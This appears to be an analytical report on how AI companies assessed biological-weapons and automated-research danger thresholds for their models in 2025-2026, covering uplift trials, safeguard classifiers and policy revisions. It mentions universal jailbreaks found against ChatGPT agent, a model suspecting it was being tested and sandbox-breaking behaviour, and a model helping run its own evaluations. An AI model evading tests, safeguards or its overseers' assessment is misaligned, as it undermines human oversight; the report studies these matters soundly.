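|---|---|---|
| Abrin, a plant toxin | 44.7% ± 4.3 (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9 (48 people) |
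| Anthrax | 37.8% ± 7.4 (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7 (33 people) |

OpenAI concluded that the agent did not have a large effect, which it defined as 0.6 standard deviations. The data support that conclusion but do not rule out a smaller effect. The ± figures are 95% intervals, so the 5.8-point gain on abrin has a margin of about √(4.3² + 7.9²) ≈ 9 points. The 95% interval for the effect therefore runs from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 15.

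More importantly, OpenAI ran this trial to test its safeguards, using a version of the product as customers would see it, whereas Anthropic had removed Claude's safeguards before its planning trial. The quizzes therefore provide some evidence that novices would get little from the protected product, but almost none about what the model could do if someone got past the protections, which is what determines whether a model is High.

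### The skill that caused concern was the product

OpenAI presented ChatGPT agent partly as a tool for doing multi-step research and writing high-quality reports, and this same ability concerned SecureBio. Two SecureBio virologists spent about ten hours with the agent and found that its citations and links, including those to obscure publications, were more accurate than those of earlier models. It could also handle background reading, experimental design and practical advice in a single conversation, while earlier models had needed the work broken up.

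ChatGPT agent can find scattered documents and combine them, which is useful to both a market analyst and a would-be attacker. Customers buy the product for this ability, so OpenAI couldn't remove it and restricted the subject matter instead. It trained the agent to refuse help with weapons and to give only general answers about research that could be misused.

This skill also complicated the testing. When a model with web access finds the answer to a test question online, its score no longer shows whether it could have solved the problem itself, and OpenAI treats such cases as contamination. That makes sense if the model has found a copy of the test. But an attacker would want the model to find a paper that contains the missing step of a procedure. A test that excludes all lookup is therefore a good measure of the model's reasoning but not of its usefulness to an attacker.

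In this case, a gain in usefulness was also a gain in dangerous capability. This reduced the margin but did not necessarily narrow the gap between usefulness and danger. Better searching does not supply the practical skill and judgement that the experts said a novice would still need.

### From harmless models to protected ones

ChatGPT agent performed much like o3 on most of OpenAI's tests, including those for hacking and AI research, where the company kept it below High. But OpenAI had previously relied on its models' limited abilities to be confident that they were safe to release. It could no longer do this for the agent in biology, so it argued instead that its safeguards would stop anyone from causing severe harm.

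The quality of the safeguards therefore mattered more than before. Training alone produced safe answers to about 88% of difficult prompts written by specialists. As a backup, an automated classifier picked out conversations about biology, and a reasoning model then checked them for dangerous content. The reasoning model caught about 84% of the dangerous cases in a deliberately hard test set. Multiplying the layers' failure rates would not give a reliable overall rate, because the test sets differed and a skilled attacker would look for prompts that defeat every layer at once.

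The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found seven universal attacks that worked on early versions of the product. OpenAI fixed all seven and accepted that others might exist. It considered the remaining risk low enough because an attacker would have to question the model for weeks or months, giving the company time to notice and ban them. This argument is weaker if the attacker spreads the work over many accounts, which OpenAI listed among the threats it was trying to prevent.

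### GPT-5 and organisational readiness

Three weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) applied the same classification to gpt-5-thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons at length before answering. OpenAI again said it lacked definitive evidence, but it gave a different reason for the classification. It described the model as still on the cusp of High and said it was acting "primarily to ensure organizational readiness" for later updates that might be more capable.

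This reasoning is closer to Anthropic's for Opus 4, and it makes the decision similarly weak evidence about the model itself. Under the cumulative argument, ChatGPT agent might already have crossed the threshold, while the August wording placed GPT-5 just short of it.

SecureBio's results show how little had changed between o3 and GPT-5. They also include Grok 4, a model from the rival company xAI.

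| SecureBio test | GPT-5 (thinking) | o3 | Grok 4 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 41.4% | 42.0% | – | 22.6% |
| The same, text questions only | 46.0% | 44.8% | 45.8% | – |
| Work with human pathogens | 53.7% | 58.3% | 51.4% | 30.8% |
| Molecular biology | 48.0% | 49.2% | 51.7% | 32.4% |
| World-Class Biology | 47.6% | 44.1% | 37.4% | – |

The virology results are not comparable with those in the agent's report because SecureBio had switched to the harder format that Anthropic used for Opus 4. The switch lowered the human score that OpenAI used for comparison from 40% to 22.1%.

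GPT-5 was no better than o3 on SecureBio's longer tasks either, doing slightly worse on two, slightly better on one and about the same on another. OpenAI added a test built from procedures that scientists had used in their own laboratories and that were not available online, and GPT-5 beat o3 on it by one percentage point. o3 still had the highest score on the older tacit-knowledge test.

Yet ChatGPT agent was the first release that OpenAI treated as High in biology, so o3 had been released without that classification. This was consistent if the purpose of the classification was to get the organisation ready, because a company has to start with some model. But if the purpose was to protect every model that the company couldn't clear, o3 should have had it too, since tests that can't clear GPT-5 can't clear a model with almost the same scores. The same applies to Grok 4. As in May, the public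 warnings were a poor guide to which models were the most capable.

### What Google's alert meant

Gemini 2.5 Deep Think works on several lines of reasoning in parallel before it answers. Google DeepMind calls its danger thresholds "critical capability levels". The relevant level in August 2025 covered models that could significantly help an attacker with few resources, substantially increasing the attacker's ability to cause a mass-casualty event. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reported that the model had reached the "early warning alert threshold" for this level.

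Google DeepMind deliberately set the alert below the critical level. When it introduced the system, it promised to test often enough to have warning before a model reached a critical level (Google DeepMind, 2024). It planned at first to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning, leaving a "safety buffer" for progress between tests. Under the version in force in August 2025, an alert still meant that a model might reach the critical level before the next round of tests.

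An alert is therefore a forecast. "Cannot rule out" describes the testers' uncertainty about the model they have now. If D is the critical level, b the buffer, c the model's measured capability and e the possible error in that measurement, the two conditions are

alert: c ≥ D − b

cannot rule out: c + e ≥ D.

Suppose the critical level D is 100 and the buffer b is 15, so the alert goes off at 85. A model that measures 90 sets it off. If the measurement is accurate to within 5 points, the model is at 95 at most, and the testers can still rule out that it has reached the critical level. If the error could be as large as 20 points, they can't. A model that measures 80 sets off no alert, but if the error could be as large as 25 points, the testers can't rule out that it has reached the critical level.

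Deep Think met both conditions for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind reported that the model had reached the alert, said it needed further study to decide whether it had reached the critical level, and wrote separately that it could not rule this out. The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks* reversed which level was certain, saying that the model had "crossed a critical threshold in some risk areas" and then that it might have reached the alert.

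The alert rested mainly on expert judgement. Eight internal and seven external experts worked through attack scenarios and estimated how much the model would raise an attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save. They disagreed about how likely an attack was to succeed without the model, but estimated that the model helped substantially more than web searches with some stages. It did not consistently get a user past every difficult step. Outside testers found occasional errors that only an expert would notice, much as OpenAI's experts had with ChatGPT agent. Google kept the scenarios secret to prevent misuse, so outsiders can't check the estimates.

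### Why the hacking alert ended differently

Deep Think had also set off an alert for helping with cyberattacks, as Gemini 2.5 Pro had before it. Google DeepMind concluded that Deep Think had not reached the critical level for cyberattacks, because it solved only 4 of 12 challenges at the level of an experienced professional. For biology, the company had no comparable test that the model clearly failed, so it could not settle whether the model had reached the critical level.

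That advantage did not last past November 2025, when the company's next major model solved 11 of the 12 challenges, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Google could still conclude that the model was below the critical level because it had prepared 13 harder challenges, and the model completed none of them. Without them, Google would have run out of difficult tests, and the gap it could certify would have narrowed for that reason alone.

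| Model and type of help | Alert | Critical level |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Think, cyberattacks | reached | not reached |
| Deep Think, weapons of mass destruction | reached | could not rule out in August, "not met" by November |
| Gemini 3 Pro, cyberattacks | reached | not reached |
| Gemini 3 Pro, weapons of mass destruction | not reached | not reached |

Google kept safeguards in place in all four cases, including the one with no alert, so their presence on a Google model doesn't show which of these findings the company had made.

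In the same November report, Google wrote that later analysis had confirmed that Deep Think was below the critical level for weapons of mass destruction. But Google did not publish the analysis, and it had changed the definition of the level in September, when Google DeepMind (2025) revised its framework to single out the threats that deserved the strictest treatment. The old definition concerned an attacker's increased ability to cause a mass-casualty event. The new one covers attackers with low to medium resources and requires additional expected harm on a severe scale.

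The change makes the absence of an alert for Gemini 3 Pro hard to interpret. That model did better than Deep Think on a set of general laboratory questions and about the same on virology troubleshooting, yet it didn't reach an alert that Deep Think had. Google DeepMind considers the revised framework better calibrated to real harm, and its experts found that Gemini 3 Pro would mostly save attackers time and give them little they couldn't find online. Both judgments may be correct, but part of the difference between the two results comes from where Google set the alert threshold, and the published evidence does not show how large that part is.

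## What later evidence said about the biological risk

The tests of 2025 left open how much these models help a beginner do laboratory work by hand. In a 2024 experiment, Anthropic had eight people carry out basic procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that the company saw no uplift, but that all the participants, even those without Claude, did surprisingly well. The experiment was too small and its tasks too easy to show much, so Anthropic helped pay for a larger trial through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

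### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, February 2026) describes an eight-week experiment in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

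The model group could use Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 series from the start, and GPT-5 from 7 August, all without safety classifiers. The trial therefore included models whose developers had been unable to rule out danger that summer.

The five tasks used harmless materials to model the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to measure small volumes of liquid accurately, grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), produce a harmless virus and measure a quantity of RNA. They received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. Before the trial, the researchers chose success at all three middle tasks, the "core sequence", as the main outcome.

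| Outcome | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Grew cells successfully, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The difference in the core sequence was not statistically significant, nor was the difference on any single task when the researchers counted all participants. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the model group did significantly better at growing cells. However, the researchers tested several outcomes without correcting for the number of tests, which weakens this evidence.

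### What nine completions can show

The main comparison depends on nine people, and two more completions in the model group would have put it ahead. The researchers planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would finish the core sequence. About 150 participants would have given them a 90% chance of detecting a difference that large, but the work proved much harder than they expected. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the internet group's actual success rate of 6.6%, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate to about 12%.

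With five completions in the internet group, the model group would have needed 13, by our calculation, to pass the researchers' test of significance. That is more than two and a half times the internet group's rate, so the trial could easily have missed a worrying effect.

In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to language models multiplies a novice's success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Novices with a language model might therefore succeed anywhere from about a quarter less often, perhaps because its advice misleads them, to more than two and a half times as often. The data are also consistent with no effect, although the researchers put the probability of at least some benefit at 85.5%. For the core sequence, they estimated a multiplier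 of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Applied to the internet group's completion rate of 6.6%, that interval gives a rate between about 4.5% and 15.5%.

The group using models had a more consistent advantage on measures of partial progress. The researchers followed participants through 22 steps, and the model group was ahead at 21 of them. It also successfully grew cells about six days sooner. This matters because a patient attacker who gets further in eight weeks may finish in sixteen.

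The trial was easier than a real weapons project in that participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or join the tasks into one project. It was harder in that they worked only four hours a day, could not study at home and could not ask anyone for help. In addition, 40% of the model group never showed a model a photograph of their work. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

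The trial is fairly good evidence that mid-2025 models gave the average novice modest help. It is hard to judge from the trial whether that help was enough to cross CBRN-3, because nobody has said whether a 1.4-fold improvement counts as "significantly" helping.

The clearest lesson from the later evidence is that written tests can overstate how much models help with laboratory work. The same generation of models beat experts on virology questions, and Opus 4 had more than doubled scores in Anthropic's planning trial. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites another study in which novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than an internet-only group on eight sets of computer-based tasks. The gains shrank when people had to do hands-on laboratory work. A model could therefore score too high on every quick test for its developer to rule out danger, yet still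 be well short of making a novice dangerous.

### Unskilled hands or bad advice

Better models will help novices if they failed because the models gave them bad advice, but may not help them much if they failed because they lacked manual skill.

Some of the trial's results suggest that participants were held back by a lack of manual skill. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, and people who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Other results suggest that bad advice from the models was a problem. Growing cells is supposed to depend on skills learned at the bench, yet more than half of the internet group managed it. Cloning went much worse, even though choosing the right DNA fragments, an important part of the task, is done on a computer. The models often got this choice wrong, and finishing the cloning task was the only one of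 the 22 steps at which the internet group did better than the group with models.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' chats and notebooks with colleagues from SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 model users who requested cloning materials had asked for the correct ones, but many of them had requested several fragments and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 made their last attempt with fragments and a method that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded.

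If better advice had put all 60 people on the right path and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. This estimate is optimistic, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. Even with a workable plan, 17 of the 29 failed, so manual skill mattered too.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They expect future trials to find more uplift. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, arguing that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. Their argument is expert opinion based on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, and a new trial would provide better evidence.

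No randomized laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared by mid-November 2026. Reflection, which makes Beam, wrote in the *Beam Model Technical Report* that its laboratory trials were at an early stage. Its published trial checked written plans for 14 features that a working protocol should have, but nobody tried the plans out.

### The "zone of ambiguity"

Anthropic replaced its safety policy six days after the date on Hong and colleagues' paper. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) explains that thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than the company expected. Its models now pass most of the biology tests that staff can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that a model's risk is low. Passing those tests is not a strong argument that the risk is high either, and Anthropic calls this situation a "zone of ambiguity". The company had supported the laboratory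 trial to get better evidence, but found those results ambiguous too, especially because stronger models exist by the time such a study ends.

Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025, the trial ended in August, and the results came out in February 2026. By then the company had released Opus 4.1, 4.5 and 4.6.

This delay weakens reassuring results more than alarming ones. If the trial had shown that Opus 4 made novices dangerous, people could have assumed the same of its stronger successors. But a finding that Opus 4 gave only modest help is little evidence of how much Opus 4.6 would give. A slow trial can therefore confirm that current models are dangerous, but even a large and well-designed one can hardly ever show that they are safe.

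Anthropic had hoped that when a model reached an important threshold, it could use its evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act. Instead, it admitted, "our internal uncertainty translates into a weak external case" for action across the industry. A company can restrict its own product because it suspects a danger, but its rivals have little reason to accept the same restrictions without stronger evidence.

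The company was explaining why it had moved to commitments it could keep on its own, so this account suits its interests. It also blamed security requirements that no company could meet alone and a political climate hostile to regulation. But the published evidence on biology supports its description.

### How "cannot rule out" became "has"

Anthropic's 2026 assessments use two thresholds, CB-1 for known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. *CB Threat Models*, part of an online summary of one of the company's system cards, defines CB-1 in almost the same way as CBRN-3, but leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons. A finding on CB-1 therefore answers nearly the same question that Anthropic could not answer for Opus 4.

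| Model | Known weapons | Next threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4, May 2025 | could not rule out | ruled out |
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | ASL-3 safeguards kept | not crossed, but harder to rule out |
| Mythos Preview, spring 2026 | likely crossed | not crossed |
| Mythos 5, June 2026 | crossed | not crossed |
| Mythos 5.1, 1 September 2026 | crossed | not crossed, "with some uncertainty" |
| Opus 5.5, 22 September 2026 | treated as crossed | treated as not crossed |

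The next threshold was CBRN-4 for the two 2025 models and CB-2 for the others. The entry for Mythos Preview is based on *Section 2*, from the same online summary, and the one for Mythos 5 on a commentary by gentic.news. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had CB-1 capabilities and could "meaningfully help" someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. By September 2026, Anthropic had gone from being unable to rule out dangerous capabilities to finding them, though in much more capable models than Opus 4.

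More than a dozen experts tried Mythos Preview and gave it a median rating of 2 out of 4 for uplift, describing it as a "force multiplier" that saved meaningful time. It scored 0.81 and 0.94 on the two long virology tasks, passing the 0.80 mark on both, while Opus 4 had passed it on only one. On virology questions with images, it scored 57.4%, compared with 22.1% for human experts.

In a trial of written virology protocols, people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, and none produced a complete protocol. The average was 5.6 with Opus 4.5 and 6.6 with the newer Opus 4.6, which suggests that the trial was too noisy to rank models that are similar in ability.

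None of this involved beginners in a laboratory. The positive finding came from the same kinds of evidence that had raised doubt in 2025, but with higher scores. The finding is reasonable because several measures rose together and the models had improved a great deal since the trial by Hong and colleagues. But saving an expert's time is different from making a novice capable, and no rule-in test of the kind CB-1 calls for has confirmed the finding.

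The finding also changed little in practice. Anthropic had already been applying biological safeguards to its leading models for a year, so it could go from saying it "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability to saying a model "has" it without building a new system of protection. With Opus 5.5, Anthropic returned to more cautious wording, saying it would "treat" the model as having CB-1 capabilities. It had found only modest differences between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1, and it kept the safeguards it used for Fable 5 and 5.1, the more restricted versions of its Mythos models.

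By contrast, Google DeepMind resolved its doubt about Gemini 2.5 Deep Think by finding that the model was below the critical level. Neither company published a laboratory result that would let outsiders check its conclusion.

### Capability and risk

A model can have CB-1 capabilities and still pose a low risk if its safeguards work. In August 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from known weapons as low. This was worse than its earlier rating because the company had found a gap in its safeguards, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025, when Anthropic introduced them, until April 2026.

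Anthropic found no evidence of misuse, according to a news report carried by Webull. This is weak evidence about how dangerous the models were, because few paid contractors would be trying to make a weapon.

CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". These users already had scientific training, so the case is more relevant to what models can do for experts than to CB-1.

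### The doubt moves to novel weapons

Anthropic confidently ruled out that Opus 4 had reached CBRN-4, the threshold for help to a state's weapons programme. Six months later, it wrote that ruling this out for Opus 4.5 was "less clear" than it would like. In a trial with experts, Opus 4.5 helped more than earlier models had, but participants still made errors that would have ruined their protocols. The company also said it did not know enough about what such a weapons programme needs, partly because the information is restricted, and better tests of the model would not remove that doubt.

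A model reaches the CB-2 threshold if it can replace the rare experts a team would need to develop a novel weapon. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) shows that the company changed this threshold too, so its findings from before and after the change may not refer to exactly the same level.

The case that models remain below CB-2 rests on their poor scientific judgment. Mythos Preview had trouble telling workable approaches from unworkable ones and tended to propose complicated plans over practical ones. Opus 5.5 still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold.

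The latest evidence comes from Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026 (NDTV Profit, *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Its system card, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes an exercise in which teams of experts had 16 hours to work with the model on difficult research problems. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to produce the same reports without it, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, however, and the model still overestimated how original its ideas were.

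These results suggest that the models are saving experts more time but do not yet supply the judgment that a novel weapon would require. The results are also hard to interpret. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model suspected it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

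The burden of proof seems to have shifted as well. Anthropic concluded, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2. Such a conclusion would probably not have been enough under its 2025 policy. gentic.news argues that measurement gaps bias these decisions towards "not crossed", and proposes intermediate warning levels to correct this. The bias did less harm for Mythos 5, because Anthropic added protections against novel weapons anyway.

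thezvi agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below CB-2, but objects that Anthropic has not made clear how high a result would have to be to cross it. He doubts that its methods would catch the decisive improvement in advance. A saving of 15 working days did not trigger the threshold, and outsiders have no way of knowing whether 30 would.

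## Thresholds for AI research, where the useful skill is the dangerous one

An AI company wants a model that can design experiments, write training code and interpret the results, but its danger threshold for AI research covers the same abilities. Usefulness and danger are different levels of these abilities, which makes the gap between them easier to measure than in biology.

In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), Anthropic gave two reasons for treating skill at AI research as dangerous. A model that did much of the research could speed up AI progress until Anthropic's methods for assessing and reducing risk no longer worked. The skill would also be an early sign that models could do other kinds of research and act with little supervision, which would increase the danger from misaligned AI and from people who control a great deal of computing power.

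The width of the gap depends on where we set the usefulness level. A company that wants a model to do a junior researcher's whole job wants the capability that Anthropic's 2025 threshold described, so the gap is zero by definition. If a company only wants its human researchers to get twice as much done, there may be a gap.

### Where the companies drew the line

| Threshold | In force from | What reaches it |
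|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, AI R&D-4 | March 2025 | a model that can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic |
| Anthropic, AI R&D-5 | March 2025 | a model that can dramatically accelerate the rate of effective scaling |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| Anthropic, version 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | models that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or a doubled pace of AI progress |
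| Anthropic, version 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | the same, with a stricter test for the doubling |
| OpenAI, High | April 2025 | as much help as a very good mid-career research engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher, compared with 2024 |
| OpenAI, Critical | April 2025 | a superhuman AI research scientist, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |

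Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy replaced both AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5. OpenAI's thresholds come from its 2025 framework. Its High threshold is itself a level of usefulness, since it measures how much a model helps OpenAI's staff.

Anthropic's threshold in version 3.1 requires that Anthropic observe or expect AI capabilities as a whole to improve twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automated research, rather than more staff or computing power, caused much of the doubling, and that the trend could lead to still faster progress.

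### Opus 4.5 and 4.6 pass the rule-out tests

Anthropic's rule-out tests for AI R&D-4 were mainly short research and programming tasks.

| Test | Limit | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small versions of Anthropic's own research tasks | 0.6 | 0.604 | 0.612 |
| Speeding up a piece of low-level code, best result | 100× | 252× | 190×, or 427× with experimental tools |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 4× | 16.5× | 34× |
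| Writing a compiler, complex test cases passed | 90% | 69.4% | 65.8% |
| Hard software problems solved, out of 45 | 22.5 | 21 | 21.2 |

Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.5 did not cross the threshold, but wrote that it was "becoming increasingly difficult" to rule this out confidently. The model had only just reached several of the limits. Anthropic noted that the tests cover short pieces of a job that requires weeks of self-directed work. It also doubted that Opus 4.5 could investigate problems, communicate and collaborate as a junior researcher does.

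By the time Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it considered most of these tests saturated and planned to stop using them. Only a score under 0.6 could rule out the dangerous capability, so 0.612 was too high, even though it is far from a perfect score.

The results also did not match the tests' intended order of difficulty. The 45 software problems were meant to be an easier checkpoint on the way to AI R&D-4, yet both models fell just short on them while passing several harder tests. Taken literally, that failure would have meant that neither model had reached the threshold. Anthropic sensibly did not rely on it, since a model that does well on harder work has probably failed the easier test for some reason other than a lack of skill.

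The 427× result is more worrying. Anthropic estimates that an expert would need about 40 hours to reach 300×. Opus 4.6 reached that level only with an experimental "scaffold", the software that gives a model its tools and organises its work. This scaffold more than doubled the model's best result, which Anthropic took as a sign that current tools were limiting what the model could do. If so, a developer can clear a model in February and find it past the threshold in May because somebody has written a better scaffold.

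Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, but called its case for ruling this out "more tenuous than for any previous model". It said the margin was unclear and expected "with high probability" that models in the near future could cross the threshold.

Anthropic's response was close to a precautionary activation. Opus 4.6 already had the ASL-3 security that AI R&D-4 required, so the remaining requirement was the written case about misaligned goals. With Opus 4.5, Anthropic had promised to write such cases for all clearly more capable frontier models, so that it would not have to make hard judgements near the threshold. It did so for Opus 4.6 in a sabotage risk report, arguing that the risk of the model's own actions contributing to a catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". Anthropic compared this caution to its handling of Opus 4 and biological weapons.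 The Opus 4.6 precaution was much less burdensome, because it added a document and no new restrictions on customers.

### When staff opinion becomes the test

With the automated tests saturated, Anthropic relied mainly on asking its own technical staff.

| | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 18, mostly from the 30 heaviest users | 16, from a wider range of roles |
| Condition for ruling out the threshold, set in advance | fewer than half think the model can replace a junior researcher, and the median boost is below 3× | none |
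| First answers on replacing a junior researcher | none said it could | 11 unlikely within three months, 3 likely, 2 already possible |
| Reported gain in productivity | median 100%, mean 220% | median 100%, mean 152% |

Taken at face value, these surveys show a gap. The median respondent said the model had doubled their productivity, while most said it could not do a junior colleague's job. Respondents said Opus 4.6 sometimes finished a week's work in less than a day with some help, but it lacked taste, struggled to change its plans when it got new information and lost track of large codebases. Anthropic's internal records showed that the model still failed a significant number of real research tasks that a junior researcher would have found straightforward. Because AI R&D-4 requires a model to do the whole job, such failures are better evidence than any forecast, but Anthropic did not publish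 how many there were or what they involved.

The fall in the mean gain does not show that Opus 4.6 was less useful, because the first survey concentrated on enthusiasts. The condition set for Opus 4.5 was also very loose. If 40% of a company's researchers believed that a model could replace their junior colleagues, the company would have good reason to worry, yet the threshold would still have been ruled out. Even the first answers about Opus 4.6, when five of 16 people (31%) gave worrying responses, would have met that part of the condition.

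Anthropic contacted all five. It reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic about the model on reflection, and it reported a final result of none out of 16. The follow-up was reasonable because several of the five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with their answers about the threshold. But Anthropic did not follow up with the 11 whose answers supported release, and some of them may have misunderstood the threshold too.

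Anthropic argued in its February 2026 *Risk Report* that Opus 4.6 posed little risk of automating research. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, examined the survey in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) and found the evidence inadequate to establish this. The lowest answer available on the key question was "unlikely", defined as less than a 50% chance, so 16 people who each thought the chance was 45% would have given the same result as 16 who thought it was zero. The survey's title and introduction stated that it would help decide whether the model needed the next level of safeguards, and the key question was in a table about capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR thought both could have nudged people towards lower answers. METR also learned that one of the five never directly answered the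 question again, so the accurate final count was 15 people below 50% and one unknown.

More broadly, METR's randomized trials with software developers have led it to distrust people's judgments of how much AI affects their work. This casts equal doubt on both halves of the apparent gap, the reported doubling of productivity and the view that the model could not replace anyone.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own measurements of the length of tasks that models can complete, and on months of use without any credible report of the model automating a risky field of science. That evidence is better than the survey, but most of it became available only after release. METR was also not fully independent, since Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, though it did not veto it or remove anything.

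thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, reacted to the reliance on a staff survey with "Yikes". He thought that Anthropic was right to release the model under ASL-3 but that its system for deciding had broken down, and that every other company's was worse.

A developer that relies on its staff to assess a model faces another difficulty, because the staff increasingly use the model to do that work. Under time pressure, Anthropic used Opus 4.6 extensively to fix the software that tested it and to analyse the results. The company acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence its own assessment this way, though it did not think this was a significant risk with Opus 4.6. As models get better at research, developers are more tempted to use them for this work, and people find it harder to check what the models did.

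### Did Anthropic move the threshold?

Anthropic dropped the AI R&D-4 threshold two weeks after publishing the sabotage report. The timing invites suspicion, because the company had just predicted that models would probably cross that threshold soon. The remaining threshold was derived from AI R&D-5, which Anthropic had always placed further away, so in this sense the company raised its written danger point.

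However, version 3.0 kept the main safeguard attached to AI R&D-4. This version has a separate threshold for models with enough access and independence to make catastrophic sabotage plausible, and Anthropic recommends that developers whose models reach it make a strong argument that sabotage is unlikely. A model can reach this threshold without being able to replace a researcher, so the new policy may address the danger from misaligned AI earlier than the old one did.

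The consequences of crossing a threshold changed more. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that the original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Under the new policy, Anthropic promises to delay highly capable models only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead or when all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures. Anthropic defines "highly capable" by the threshold for automated research, so a higher threshold also means that these promises take effect later.

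Version 3.1 clarified that "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" meant doubling the pace of progress, though readers could have taken it to mean doubling researchers' productivity (Anthropic, 2026). The distinction mattered because the median respondent in both staff surveys had already reported a doubling of productivity. Under the productivity reading, Anthropic's own survey would have suggested that Opus 4.6 was at the threshold.

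The two readings differ greatly. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, a ninefold improvement overall. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, an 81-fold improvement. If computing power still only triples, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one (3 × 3 × 3).

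Now suppose that the pace of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of research effort, because faster researchers still have to wait for experiments to finish. If everyone's productivity doubles, algorithmic progress becomes about 1.4 times as fast, and overall progress becomes (1 + 1.4)/2 = 1.2 times as fast. Doubling the overall pace would take nine times the research effort. The square root is only an assumption, but the example shows that staff could be right that their output had doubled while the company remained far from the threshold.

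Anthropic said the clarification left the substance of the policy largely unchanged. That is fair as far as the pace of progress goes, since "two years of progress in one" most naturally means pace. METR also gave some support for measuring pace when it objected that ruling out full automation is not enough, because progress could speed up enormously if AI did all the research and people only chose its direction. A threshold based on pace covers that case, which AI R&D-4 did not clearly cover.

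The July revision is harder to describe as a clarification, because it narrows the April definition. Under version 3.4, Anthropic also requires the pace to be double the fastest extended progress it has seen without significant help from AI, measured over at least three generations of models. Suppose the best past pace was 10 units a year, progress without AI would now have slowed to 5 because ideas are harder to find, and AI brings it back to 10. Progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI, so it could meet the April definition, but the July definition requires 20. Anthropic also replaced "could lead to even greater acceleration" with "seems likely to", which is harder to satisfy.

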